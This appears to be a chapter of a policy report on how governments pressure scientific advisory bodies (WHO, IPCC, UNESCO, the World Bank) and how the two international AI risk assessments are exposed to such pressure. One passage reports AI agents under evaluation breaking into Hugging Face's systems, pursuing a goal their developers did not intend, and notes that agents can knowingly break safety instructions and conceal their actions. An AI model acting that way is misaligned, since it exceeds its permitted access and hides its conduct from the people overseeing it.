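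## Changing advice after it has been published

In early 2020 WHO was advising the public about a disease that scientists had known of for only a few weeks, and some of its advice was bound to need changing. A body that never revises its advice keeps repeating its early mistakes. But if a body can change its published advice, a government can press it to do so, and readers who notice that a sentence has been deleted from a website can't tell from the deletion alone whether scientists or officials wanted it removed.

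### Five checks on a revision

Readers can learn more by asking five things about the change:

1. **What prompted it?** It could be a new study, an error that a reader spotted, or a complaint from a government.
2. **What evidence did the body cite?** Other scientists can check a named study or dataset, but not a general reference to "evolving science".
3. **Who decided?** The experts behind the original advice are better placed to judge new evidence than a press office or a director's staff.
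4. **Can readers still see the old version?** Without it, they can't judge how much has changed.
5. **Did the body record dissent?** If some of its experts disagreed, their reasons show where the evidence was weak.

A revision record would answer most of these questions. It is a public account of what changed in a document, when and why it changed, who requested the change and who decided to make it.

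A quick reversal can pass the main checks. In late May 2020 WHO suspended its trial of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine because a study in The Lancet seemed to show more deaths among COVID-19 patients who took it. About a week later WHO resumed the trial. Ren (2020), in *WHO Technical Group Advises Public Mask Use To Prevent COVID-19 Transmission*, reports that a review of the evidence had found no significant rise in deaths and that the trial's advisory committee had recommended continuing. WHO had changed its position twice in two weeks, but anyone could see which study and which committee lay behind each step. (The Lancet retracted the study the next day.)

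None of the checks is conclusive, because a body under pressure can often find some evidence for the change it has been told to make. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 revisions result from pressure, and that bodies cite specific new evidence for 40% of those and 80% of the honest ones. Then 760 revisions cite new evidence, and 40 of them (about 5%) result from pressure. The other 240 cite none, and 60 of them (25%) result from pressure. Readers should be more suspicious of a revision that cites no new evidence, but in this example three-quarters of such revisions are still honest.

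### The missing line on herbal remedies

In early March 2020, WHO's website listed four things that were not effective against COVID-19 and could be harmful: smoking, wearing multiple masks, taking antibiotics without advice, and taking traditional herbal remedies. A few days later, WHO had removed herbal remedies from the list. China Daily's *Is there anything I should not do?* (2020) reproduces the list as it stood at the end of the month, with only the other three items.

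Many people suspected that WHO had removed its advice against herbal remedies to please China, where hospitals were treating COVID-19 patients with traditional medicine. *WHO removes guidance against taking herbal remedies for COVID-19* (Leng, 2020), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cites official claims that more than 60,000 patients had received traditional medicine by mid-February and that 92% had improved. These figures are weak evidence that the treatment worked, since most people with COVID-19 recover anyway and the article gives no comparison with untreated patients.

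For a short time, the English page still had the line but the Chinese page did not. Yip (2020) complained about this on 8 March in *Different languages different advice?*, an update to a petition for Tedros's resignation. Yip wrote that WHO had given this advice in every language except Chinese, and had then deleted it everywhere instead of adding it to the Chinese page.

WHO gave a different account in a clarification that the Chinese news site Huanqiu reposted on 10 March in *世卫:很多人用传统草本药物缓解新冠肺炎轻症,官网已删除“人们不应使用传统草本药物”表述* (2020). According to WHO, its news and risk communications teams decided to remove the line at an editorial meeting in Geneva on 4 March. They removed it from the Chinese page on 6 March, the English page on 7 March and the pages in the other four official languages on 8 March. WHO said the dates differed because the teams needed time to work on each page.

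When WHO clarified who had decided on the change, it mentioned only communications staff and no expert group, which does not inspire confidence. It also cited no study. It said the line was "too broad" and ignored the many people who use traditional medicines to relieve milder symptoms, but a remedy's popularity is not evidence that it works.

WHO could have made the better argument that its list did not distinguish between drinking a herbal tea for a sore throat and relying on herbs to cure COVID-19. Only the second was clearly a bad idea, so WHO could have narrowed the line instead of deleting it. It did something similar elsewhere on its website that spring, telling readers that traditional remedies might ease symptoms but that no medicine had been shown to prevent or cure the disease. Firstpost's *Traditional medicines should be scientifically tested for efficacy, side effects against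 coronavirus* quotes a later WHO statement warning that people were proposing many plants without evidence of "quality, safety and efficacy", and that untested products could give a false sense of security. WHO would have had little reason to publish such warnings if it had given in to demands to endorse herbal cures.

The order of the deletions doesn't settle the matter either. WHO might have changed the Chinese page first to please Beijing, or the Chinese team might simply have been the quickest. No public document shows that China asked for the change. Later research can't justify it, because nobody had the results in March 2020. (Xinhua's *Traditional Chinese medicines beneficial in treatment of COVID-19* (2022), from China's state news agency, describes a favourable report by WHO after 21 experts met two years later.)

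WHO could have avoided much of the suspicion with very little effort by putting a dated note on every page on 6 March, giving the decision and the reason. Readers of the English page would then have known that the line was about to be removed. Instead, WHO removed the old line without a note, so people had to rely on screenshots and web archives to establish what each page had contained. WHO explained itself only after readers had noticed the difference.

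### The change of advice on masks

Early in the pandemic, according to RNZ, WHO argued that there was not enough evidence for healthy people to wear masks in public. On 5 June 2020 it advised governments to encourage the public to wear them in certain settings where the virus was spreading widely. It suggested fabric masks in places such as shops, workplaces and public transport, and medical masks for people who were 60 or over or had underlying conditions when they could not keep their distance from others.

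WHO attributed the change in its advice on masks to new evidence. On 12 July Deborah Cohen, then medical correspondent for the BBC's Newsnight, wrote on Twitter that several sources had given the programme a different explanation. They said that the WHO committee reviewing the evidence had not backed masks, and that WHO had recommended them because of political lobbying. Cohen added that WHO had not denied this when asked.

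Reporting from the time counts against the simplest version of that claim. Two days before the change, Ren reported that a WHO advisory group on infectious hazards had recommended public mask use, particularly in closed, poorly ventilated places where many people were infected. A WHO-sponsored review of earlier studies, published in The Lancet at about the same time, concluded that masks could greatly reduce the risk of infection, though it found few robust studies.

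However, WHO had more than one committee. Its new guidance, *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020), names a different one, a guidance development group on infection prevention that met at least once a week. The guidance reports that the "great majority" of this group supported its recommendations on masks in hospitals and clinics, but it reports no view from the group on masks for the general public and attributes that new advice only to WHO. Cohen's sources may therefore have been right about this committee, even though the other one supported masks. WHO could have settled the question by publishing what each group had advised.

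WHO acknowledged that widespread mask use by healthy people was "not yet supported by high quality or direct scientific evidence". In trials among students in American university residences, masks may have reduced flu-like illness but had no effect on laboratory-confirmed flu. WHO changed its advice anyway because of studies showing that people without symptoms could spread the virus, observations from countries where the public wore masks, people's values and preferences, and the difficulty of keeping a distance in crowded places.

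Several of these reasons are not evidence that masks work. The infectious-hazards group suggested another such reason, that masks could show solidarity as lockdowns ended. But WHO could properly consider such reasons because it was recommending action. "Lobbying" could mean that health ministries told WHO what they had learnt from their own mask rules, which would be legitimate input, or that they pressed WHO to stop contradicting those rules. Cohen's sources did not say publicly which they meant.

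The evidence may also have supported the change that governments wanted. Many governments had already told people to wear masks, and KFF Health News' *WHO Recommends Wearing Face Masks In What Critics See As Long-Overdue Acknowledgment* (2020) shows that WHO's critics thought it had waited too long. If governments hurried WHO into a change that the evidence already justified, they improved the advice, even though their method was bad.

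WHO handled the documents better than it had handled the list of remedies. The June guidance begins with the main differences from the 6 April version. The Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office for the Americas, kept the April version in its evidence library, and a copy of that version's web page has a note from WHO referring readers to the June one. WHO's *Mask use in the context of COVID-19* (2020) updated the guidance again in December and once more listed the subjects on which WHO had new evidence. Readers can therefore trace the change in position, but not the disagreements behind it. WHO does not give the size of the minority implied by the phrase "great majority", or its reasons.

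### When politicians were right about opioids

WHO published guidance in 2011 to help governments make controlled medicines such as morphine available, and followed it in 2012 with guidelines on treating persistent pain in children. Both addressed a serious lack of access to opioids, which leaves people in much of the world to die in pain.

In May 2019 two members of the US Congress, the Democrat Katherine Clark and the Republican Hal Rogers, published the report *Corrupting Influence*. They alleged that Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, had influenced both documents through people and organisations it funded. They pointed to the 2011 guidance's statement that patients taking opioids at the prescribed dose had "no need to fear accidental death or dependence". By 2019 hundreds of thousands of Americans had died of opioid overdoses, and many had first taken the drugs on prescription.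 Purdue denied the allegations.

WHO announced in June that it was withdrawing the 2011 guidance, and it withdrew the children's guidelines later that summer. It cited new scientific evidence and said the withdrawal would also address the concerns about experts' conflicts of interest.

Political pressure exposed a real fault in WHO's guidance that WHO's own procedures had missed for eight years. Clark and Rogers made their argument in public, with documents that others could check, and they were right that the statement on dependence was unsafe. On the first check alone, this would look like the worst of the three cases, because politicians from the country that paid most towards WHO's budget had attacked the guidance and WHO began withdrawing it within about a month. The US contribution may have affected how fast WHO acted, and a patients' group with the same evidence might have waited longer.

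The withdrawal also had drawbacks. Palliative care organisations protested that WHO had not consulted them and had offered no replacement. They feared that officials in countries with hardly any morphine would conclude that WHO now opposed opioids even for dying patients. WHO did not publish new guidelines on children's chronic pain until December 2020, so doctors had no current WHO guidelines on the subject for more than a year.

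The accusation was about who had influenced the guidance, and evidence of influence does not show that every sentence is wrong. WHO could have removed or flagged the unsafe claim at once, then asked experts with no industry links which other recommendations depended on it. This would have taken longer than withdrawing everything, but doctors would have known what they could still rely on.

### Changes made before readers saw the text

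The five checks work only if readers know that something has changed. In May 2016 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published *World Heritage and Tourism in a Changing Climate* with the UN Environment Programme and a US advocacy group, the Union of Concerned Scientists. The report covered 31 sites in 29 countries but none in Australia, although the Great Barrier Reef was suffering severe coral bleaching that year.

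The Guardian discovered that the draft had included a section on the reef and shorter passages on Kakadu National Park and Tasmania's forests. The Australian environment department had seen the draft and objected, and UNESCO removed every mention of the country. The department confirmed that it had intervened and argued that the report confused the sites' heritage status with the risks they faced from climate change and tourism. It also said that negative comments about Australian sites had hurt tourism.

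UNESCO could have met the first objection with a clearer title or a sentence of explanation. The second had nothing to do with the section's accuracy, so this was a case of successful state pressure. Australia dealt with UNESCO privately. In an IPCC session, other governments could have defended the section, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin might have recorded the exchange. A record of changes to the published report would not have shown the removal, because UNESCO removed the passages before publication.

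The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports provide a better-documented example, though the Bank is a lender, not an advisory body. The series began in 2003, and from the 2006 edition the Bank ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a business. Governments competed for higher places. China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition and 85th in the draft of the 2018 edition, but the published version of the 2018 edition ranked it 78th again.

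The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the Bank's board, reported in September 2021 that Chinese officials had complained about the ranking while the Bank's leaders were negotiating a capital increase with member governments, including China. Aides to the president, Jim Yong Kim, had asked staff to look at changes to the method, such as adding data from Hong Kong. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and an adviser, Simeon Djankov, had pressed for changes to China's own data. Staff then revised some of the answers on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, which raised China by seven places.

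Georgieva, who had since become head of the IMF, rejected the findings about her role. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the report at the Bank, said she had not pressed him to alter the data. The IMF's board reviewed the matter in October 2021 and kept her in her post, saying the evidence did not "conclusively demonstrate" an improper role. The evidence that the ranking was changed is therefore stronger than the evidence about who was responsible. Because China was an important shareholder, its complaint gave the Bank's managers a reason to look for new figures, whether or not it dictated them.

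The Bank had suspended the series in August 2020 after staff reported irregularities. That December it published corrected rankings for four countries.

| Edition | Country | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | 78 | 85 |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | 62 | 63 |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | 16 | 16 |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | 34 | 28 |

Some of these differences are small, and the irregularities had lowered Azerbaijan's ranking by six places. But for three years, anyone who compared the 2017 and 2018 editions would have seen China in the same position and had no reason to ask questions. The later revision removed the effect of pressure, which is another reason not to treat revisions as suspicious in themselves.

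Investigators could reconstruct what happened because the Bank had kept the drafts and emails and staff spoke up. The Bank closed the series on the day it released the investigators' report. This ended the competition for places in the rankings, but researchers also lost an annual source of comparable data. The Bank did not publish the first edition of a replacement, *Business Ready*, until 2024.

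### How the climate panel learnt to correct errors

The chapter on Asia in the IPCC's 2007 report on the impacts of climate change wrongly stated that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 or sooner was "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. It cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article. A 1996 scientific report had given a similar forecast for glaciers outside the polar regions, but for 2350.

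The panel's reviewers had a chance to catch this. Japan's government, for example, asked how certain the claim was, but the authors left it in. The claim did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers.

In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a discussion paper by the geologist V. K. Raina that questioned whether Himalayan glaciers were retreating unusually fast. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC's estimated date for the glaciers' disappearance was wrong, although the Indian government had an interest in the subject and Raina's paper had weaknesses. Glaciologists traced the error to its sources, and on 20 January 2010 the panel's leaders admitted that the estimate was "poorly substantiated" and that its authors had not properly applied the panel's standards of evidence. They said the broader conclusion, that shrinking glaciers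 would reduce water supplies, still held.

The statement passes most of the five checks. The IPCC's leaders identified the paragraph, explained what was wrong with it and put their names to the explanation. But they did this about ten weeks after the Indian paper appeared, and Pachauri had first attacked the critic instead of checking the claim. The panel had no agreed way of handling such complaints.

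Critics soon found other mistakes. The same report stated that 55% of the Netherlands lay below sea level. The correct figure was 26%, with another 29% at risk of flooding from rivers. The faulty wording had come from a Dutch government agency, which acknowledged its error. A correction procedure also has to deal with wrong information that governments supply without wanting to influence the findings.

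In March 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the panel worked. Its committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported that August. It judged the assessment process successful overall but recommended stronger checks that authors respond to reviewers' comments, clearer rules for using sources outside scientific journals, and a policy on conflicts of interest. It also criticised the panel's slow response to reports of errors.

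Governments adopted a protocol for handling errors at the IPCC's session in Abu Dhabi in May 2011. Anyone who suspects an error can write to the secretariat, which passes the claim to the scientists leading the relevant working group. They decide whether the protocol covers the claim and, if it does, involve the chapter's authors in assessing it. If they confirm the error, the IPCC publishes a correction. Governments can also use this process, but they have to identify an error.

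The IPCC's error protocol covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had when they wrote the report. It excludes differences of interpretation and research published later. A government therefore can't use the protocol to reopen a judgement it dislikes, or to have a finding rewritten because one new study contradicts it. The IPCC deals with new research in its next report.

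That division gives published findings strong protection, but it suits subjects where a delay of a few years is tolerable. WHO could not have waited until its next major report to change its advice on masks. A body in that position needs one procedure for correcting mistakes and another for updating advice as evidence arrives, and a body that assesses AI would need both too. Updates are harder to protect from pressure than corrections, because experts have to judge whether the new evidence is strong enough, and a government that wants different advice can always claim that it is strong enough.

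## How the two international assessments of AI risk are exposed to pressure

The two international assessments of AI risk need frequent updating because the systems they describe change within months. Neither needs governments to approve its text, so delegates can't delete most of a section overnight as they did in Berlin. Governments can still influence who writes the assessments, who pays for them and how long they continue. They can also limit the evidence the authors see, which is probably their most important means of influence.

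### One chair and one host government

After the Bletchley summit of November 2023, Yoshua Bengio published an interim version of the International AI Safety Report in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Each came out before an international summit on AI.

*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) states that Bengio, as chair, had authority to set the report's scope and choose its writers and senior advisers. The writers summarise research on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. Government-nominated advisers may give only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

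That last rule gives the authors only limited protection. The IPCC doesn't recommend policies either, yet its delegates argued for three days over how to group countries. The chair's final say protects the authors more, because a government that dislikes a sentence has to persuade a scientist who doesn't need its consent. If he refuses, the government can only withhold its support from the whole report.

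However, this makes the report depend heavily on one person and on the government that supports his work. Kahl reports that the UK, which supplies the secretariat, gave notice in April 2025 of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. Mila would employ researchers and writers for the report. A British research programme, the Alignment Project, has since awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio also founded. He sits on the programme's advisory board, but the government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing who gets grants. Officials assessed conflicts of interest in the Mila contract, as the law requires, but a minister did not say whether the government would publish even a summary of their assessment.

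Kahl, who writes a personal blog, presents these as questions for the institutions and not as allegations against Bengio. The Mila contract also has a sensible purpose, since writers at Mila answer to the chair and not to British officials. It may therefore make the drafting more independent of the secretariat while tying the chair's institute more closely to British money. The British government could use such ties to ask for softer wording, but nothing public suggests it has.

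It could also choose a different chair. Bengio's last documented term ended on 31 March 2026, and Kahl found no record of a renewal. As with the climate panel, the chair may understand that they could be replaced even if no government says so.

Bengio's team prepared the first edition while Joe Biden was president, and it appeared nine days after President Trump took office. The United States backed that edition but declined to back the second. Bengio confirmed the decision and said that the US had commented on earlier versions. It is unclear whether the administration objected to the contents or simply did not want to join another international project, having left WHO and the IPCC the month before.

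The US refusal to endorse the report removed nothing from it, because Bengio never needed US endorsement, and American scientists could still write and review it. The refusal matters more for how governments use the findings. Negotiators whose governments have endorsed the same report can start from its evidence, but American negotiators can now say that their government never accepted this one.

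### What governments gave up when they created the UN panel

The UN panel divides authority among 40 people. The General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the resolution, the panel is to produce one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing any. It may also produce shorter "thematic briefs".

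Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve.

Some governments had wanted a closer relationship with the UN panel. It has no equivalent of the IPCC's plenary, where all member states meet to set the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution. Researchers had nonetheless offered designs during the talks, including *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). Developing countries did not get the guidance channel they had wanted, and the Secretary-General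 need only give "due consideration" to the people governments nominate.

The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to both write and apply its rules. This keeps governments out of the drafting, but if a government complains that the panel ignored its scientists, the members can't point to a procedure that government accepted in advance.

Governments also tried to keep some distance between the panel and UN staff. Oweke describes UN agencies competing for mandates and donations, sometimes by lobbying governments. Member states were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, so the resolution asked for support from across the UN system. In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat under Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, with staff from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) and UNESCO.

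Besides organising meetings, these staff provide "substantive support" when the panel asks for it, according to the United Nations. This could include help with drafting. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the office has a policy mandate of its own. The office could benefit from a report that makes international governance of AI look urgent. A government with a complaint might also find it easier to approach these officials than 40 scientists in different countries.

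António Guterres's term as UN Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026. His successor will oversee the secretariat and probably recommend the panel's next members. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and the UK can each veto a candidate. These five governments therefore have a great deal of power over who runs the organisation that supports the panel, although they have no special power over the panel itself.

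### The appointment vote and the review in 2027

On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 people Guterres had recommended, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the US, said the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to Inquirer. She also objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel. The first objection is weak, because the panel can't set rules and so has no authority over AI. The second is stronger. ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. But knowing who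 reviewed them doesn't tell outsiders why these 40 were chosen over the rest.

Ukraine supported the panel's creation but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia nominated, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Its delegate said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Whether or not this would affect the member's judgement, the objection shows a limit of the personal-capacity rule. The rule forbids members to take instructions, but many will still need a job, a grant or a visa from a government that can read what they have signed.

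The limit of two members per nationality doesn't solve this either. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. Since the panel lists only two Americans, at least two of those four count towards other countries' limits. The US government has influence over companies based in the US, so it may be able to influence more than two members. China could have similar influence over people of any nationality who work for Chinese institutions.

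The resolution also leaves the panel's future open. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the panel. The panel's work is closely tied to the diplomatic calendar, as the dates below show.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | Panel releases its preliminary report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva |
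| 21 September 2026 | Panel releases its first thematic brief as leaders gather for the General Assembly |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, in New York |
| September 2027 | Review of the Global Digital Compact |
| 11 February 2029 | Members' terms end |

The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), and the panel must present its annual report at the Dialogue. If the report is ready for May, members will publish their most thorough assessment about four months before governments discuss the panel's future, based on the meeting dates in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026). Members could then hold back a warning without any government asking them to, because they know that publishing it might lead governments to take away part of the panel's mandate.

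The panel would probably survive a vote on its renewal if countries divided as they did in February. Opponents would need to win over 58 of the 117 countries that supported the appointments, far more than the 14 that could have kept Robert Watson as chair of the IPCC. But the Assembly created the panel by consensus. If governments want to renew it by consensus too, a few states could demand a narrower remit in return for their agreement.

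### Money, interests and the preliminary report

The resolution gave the panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and encouraged governments, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. When Guterres presented his list of candidates in February 2026, a journalist asked how this would work at an organisation that expected to run out of money in July. He said he was sure there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", according to the United Nations transcript.

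The preliminary report lists the panel's donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. The United States and China are not donors, so they can't threaten to withdraw a donation, but they can still hurt the panel indirectly by not paying their general UN dues. With so few donors, each one may matter a great deal, but the report doesn't give the amount or conditions of any donation.

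This is one of several complaints in a critique that Tucker and colleagues published a week after the report. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel. The critics stress that the missing details are not evidence of capture. The preliminary report contains no individual declarations of interests, and they note that other scientific bodies handle members' interests in different ways. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them.

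They also say it is unclear whether governments filter the panel's text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that it had "full discretion" over the report's content. Nothing public contradicts this, but such a statement rules out only a formal right of approval, not private requests.

Their complaint about disagreement is harder to answer, because the panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. The report instead describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Readers therefore can't tell which members, if any, disagree with which findings.

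This disclaimer gives members some protection against retaliation, an advantage the critics don't mention. If officials at home are angry about a sentence, a member can reply that they never personally endorsed it. But the disclaimer would also protect a timid member by hiding that they had persuaded colleagues to weaken a finding because their government disliked it.

Tucker and colleagues also ask why the report puts frontier AI (the most capable systems) and catastrophic risk ahead of the inequalities and everyday harms that existing systems cause. They observe that these priorities match the research interests of some prominent members, whose integrity they don't doubt. This may be because people who study a risk are more aware of it. But because the panel hasn't explained how it ranked its topics, a government that dislikes the emphasis can attribute it to the members' interests and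 ignore the evidence.

In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. An acknowledged conflict doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. According to Kahl, the UN assessed candidates' declared interests before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, such as stepping aside from certain decisions. The UN may have known about such ties and dealt with them properly, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the declarations. In late 2026 there was still no sign that the panel had published rules of procedure or a policy on interests, although it may have adopted some internally.

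Bengio leads both bodies and they draw on much of the same research, so readers learn less when the two assessments agree than they would if the bodies were entirely separate. In the earlier worked example, one warning raised the chance of high risk from 30% to 79%. A second warning from an entirely separate and equally accurate body would raise it to 97%. If the second body only repeated the first, the chance would stay at 79%. The two AI assessments fall somewhere between these cases, because the UN panel has 39 other members who could disagree with Bengio.

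### Evidence that companies and two countries hold

The AI bodies depend for evidence first on companies, and then on the governments that can give those companies orders, whereas WHO had to bargain with one government for evidence about Wuhan.

Climate scientists in dozens of countries can measure temperatures and carbon dioxide for themselves, but few people outside an AI developer can examine how it trained a system or what the system did in internal tests. The preliminary report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own products. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel still relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this. The panel may have had little choice, since it is only allowed to synthesise existing research, much of which comes from developers. Readers still need to know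 which findings would hold without the companies' own figures.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that leading developers have begun restricting the release of models that exceed their internal risk thresholds. This is often a responsible decision, but it may leave independent researchers with the least access to the most dangerous models.

The panel also cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Most other countries can't build the leading models or inspect them properly. If the US and Chinese governments both discouraged companies from sharing test results, researchers elsewhere would struggle to replace the missing evidence. Each government could do this for its own reasons, without coordinating with the other.

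A government can also cut off access to AI models by direct order. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount. The UN panel was about to publish its preliminary report at the time. Nothing suggests that the department had the panel in mind, and it may have had good security reasons. But researchers who wanted to check a claim about either model during those days would presumably have had to rely on what Anthropic told them.

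The UN Scientific Panel on AI's first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), shows how much an advisory body can do when evidence does come out. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the brief, published on 21 September, the panel found that the agents had a misaligned goal (one their developers did not intend), the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. It also warned that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and conceal their actions.

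The panel was fortunate that the incident had a victim outside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports in August. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the company might have been the only one to know, and a government that wanted to avoid alarm would have had to persuade only one company to keep quiet.

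National security gives governments another reason to withhold evidence, and sometimes it is a good one. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help companies repair them and intelligence services exploit them. Publishing details of the model's capabilities might also help criminals. An advisory body therefore can't assume that every refusal to share evidence is an attempt to hide bad news, but it also can't tell from the refusal alone whether the evidence would change its conclusions.

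The UN panel's limited remit adds to this difficulty. The resolution excludes military purposes but does not define them. A government that disliked a finding about cyberattacks could argue that the subject was military, and the panel has no agreed procedure for settling such a dispute. In the Hugging Face case, the panel seems to have treated an attack by a civilian company's agents as within its remit.

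### Findings that age within months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times as long in the year between annual reports, and roughly two to three times as long during a delay of only six months.

A government may therefore achieve something by delay alone, as with the timetable for the climate reports. It doesn't need to make the authors change a sentence if it can hold back test results until the model tested is obsolete. After publication, a government can also easily respond that a finding is out of date. If a report concludes that a company's agents sometimes ignore instructions, the government can say that the company has since released a safer version. This may be true, but the authors will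 have trouble checking if they need the company's permission to test the new version.

Publishing faster reduces this problem but leaves less time for review. IPCC assessments take six to seven years, which allows several rounds of comments. According to Oweke, the UN panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The panel released its brief on Hugging Face as an "advance unedited version" about ten weeks after the attack. A short schedule gives governments less time to organise opposition to a draft, but it makes mistakes more likely, and a government can use a mistake to discredit sound findings.

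### Public opposition and private pressure

The public record contains considerable opposition to the two AI assessments, but no case in which a government got either body to change a finding. The United States refused to back the second International AI Safety Report and voted against the UN panel's members, both of which were open political decisions. These decisions may have made some experts more cautious, but neither is evidence that they did. Ukraine complained about one person's links to Russia, which was also not a demand to change the text.

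Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that, when the Assembly appointed the members, China urged the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own expertise and infrastructure) as a "core issue". The preliminary report discusses national capacity at length, but the members had good reasons to write about it without China's encouragement. Resolution 79/325 had already stressed the subject, and many of the members come from countries with little computing power. China also made its request in public, where other governments could respond. Governments have a similar opportunity at the co-chairs' briefings to the General Assembly, which the resolution allows up to twice a year. At one of them, the opening speaker said that the panel was there "to hear your views", according to the United Nations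 transcript.

The absence of private pressure from the public record is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The public learnt that UNESCO had removed Australia from its report on climate change only because a newspaper found the draft. If there is a 20% chance that a government has privately got one of the bodies to soften a finding, and a quarter of such cases become public within a year, then a year with no disclosure lowers the chance only to about 16%.

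Until there is better evidence, people will judge these bodies partly by how they expect pressure to bias them, and they disagree about this. The US government worries about authoritarian states, while Tucker and colleagues worry that prominent members' interests have given catastrophic risk too much space. Readers of the Byline Times investigation may worry that financial ties make the panel too lenient toward AI companies. The September brief criticized OpenAI severely, so readers who expect the panel to be lenient should find it more convincing. Those who expect the panel to be alarmist will discount the brief, and might add that Bengio's LawZero works on alternatives to today's AI agents. That gives him a professional interest in the subject, although it's also part of the reason he knows so much about it.

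## Which safeguards reduce the problem, and what each costs

An AI panel could borrow most of its safeguards from older advisory bodies, but each one blocks only some kinds of pressure. For example, a panel that controls the text of its reports can still run out of money, and secure funding does not help it assess a model that a company won't let outsiders test. Most safeguards also have drawbacks, such as slower work, less evidence or weaker support from governments.

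### How many governments it takes to delete a sentence

Both AI bodies leave the text to experts, while the IPCC needs governments to agree on every line of its summary. While governments were still negotiating, a University of Oxford paper, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), suggested a middle course. A group of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would draft an annual report. A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, could make each amendment only by a two-thirds majority. Any one state could add a footnote recording its dissent.

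Two-thirds of 40 is 26.7, so 27 states would have to vote for a deletion and 14 could prevent it.

| Rule | States needed to delete a sentence | States that can save it | States that can stop the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author control (both AI bodies) | No number is enough | None needed | None |
| Consensus (IPCC summary) | One, if it keeps objecting | None, unless the objector gives way | One |
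| Oxford proposal | 27 of 40 | 14 | 14 |

A sentence enters an IPCC summary only when no government objects, so it stays out if governments can't agree, whereas the Oxford proposal would keep it in. This default matters more than the size of the majority. In Berlin, four governments led the attempt to delete the sentence on fossil fuel subsidies and got it weakened, but on the Oxford council they would have needed 23 more votes.

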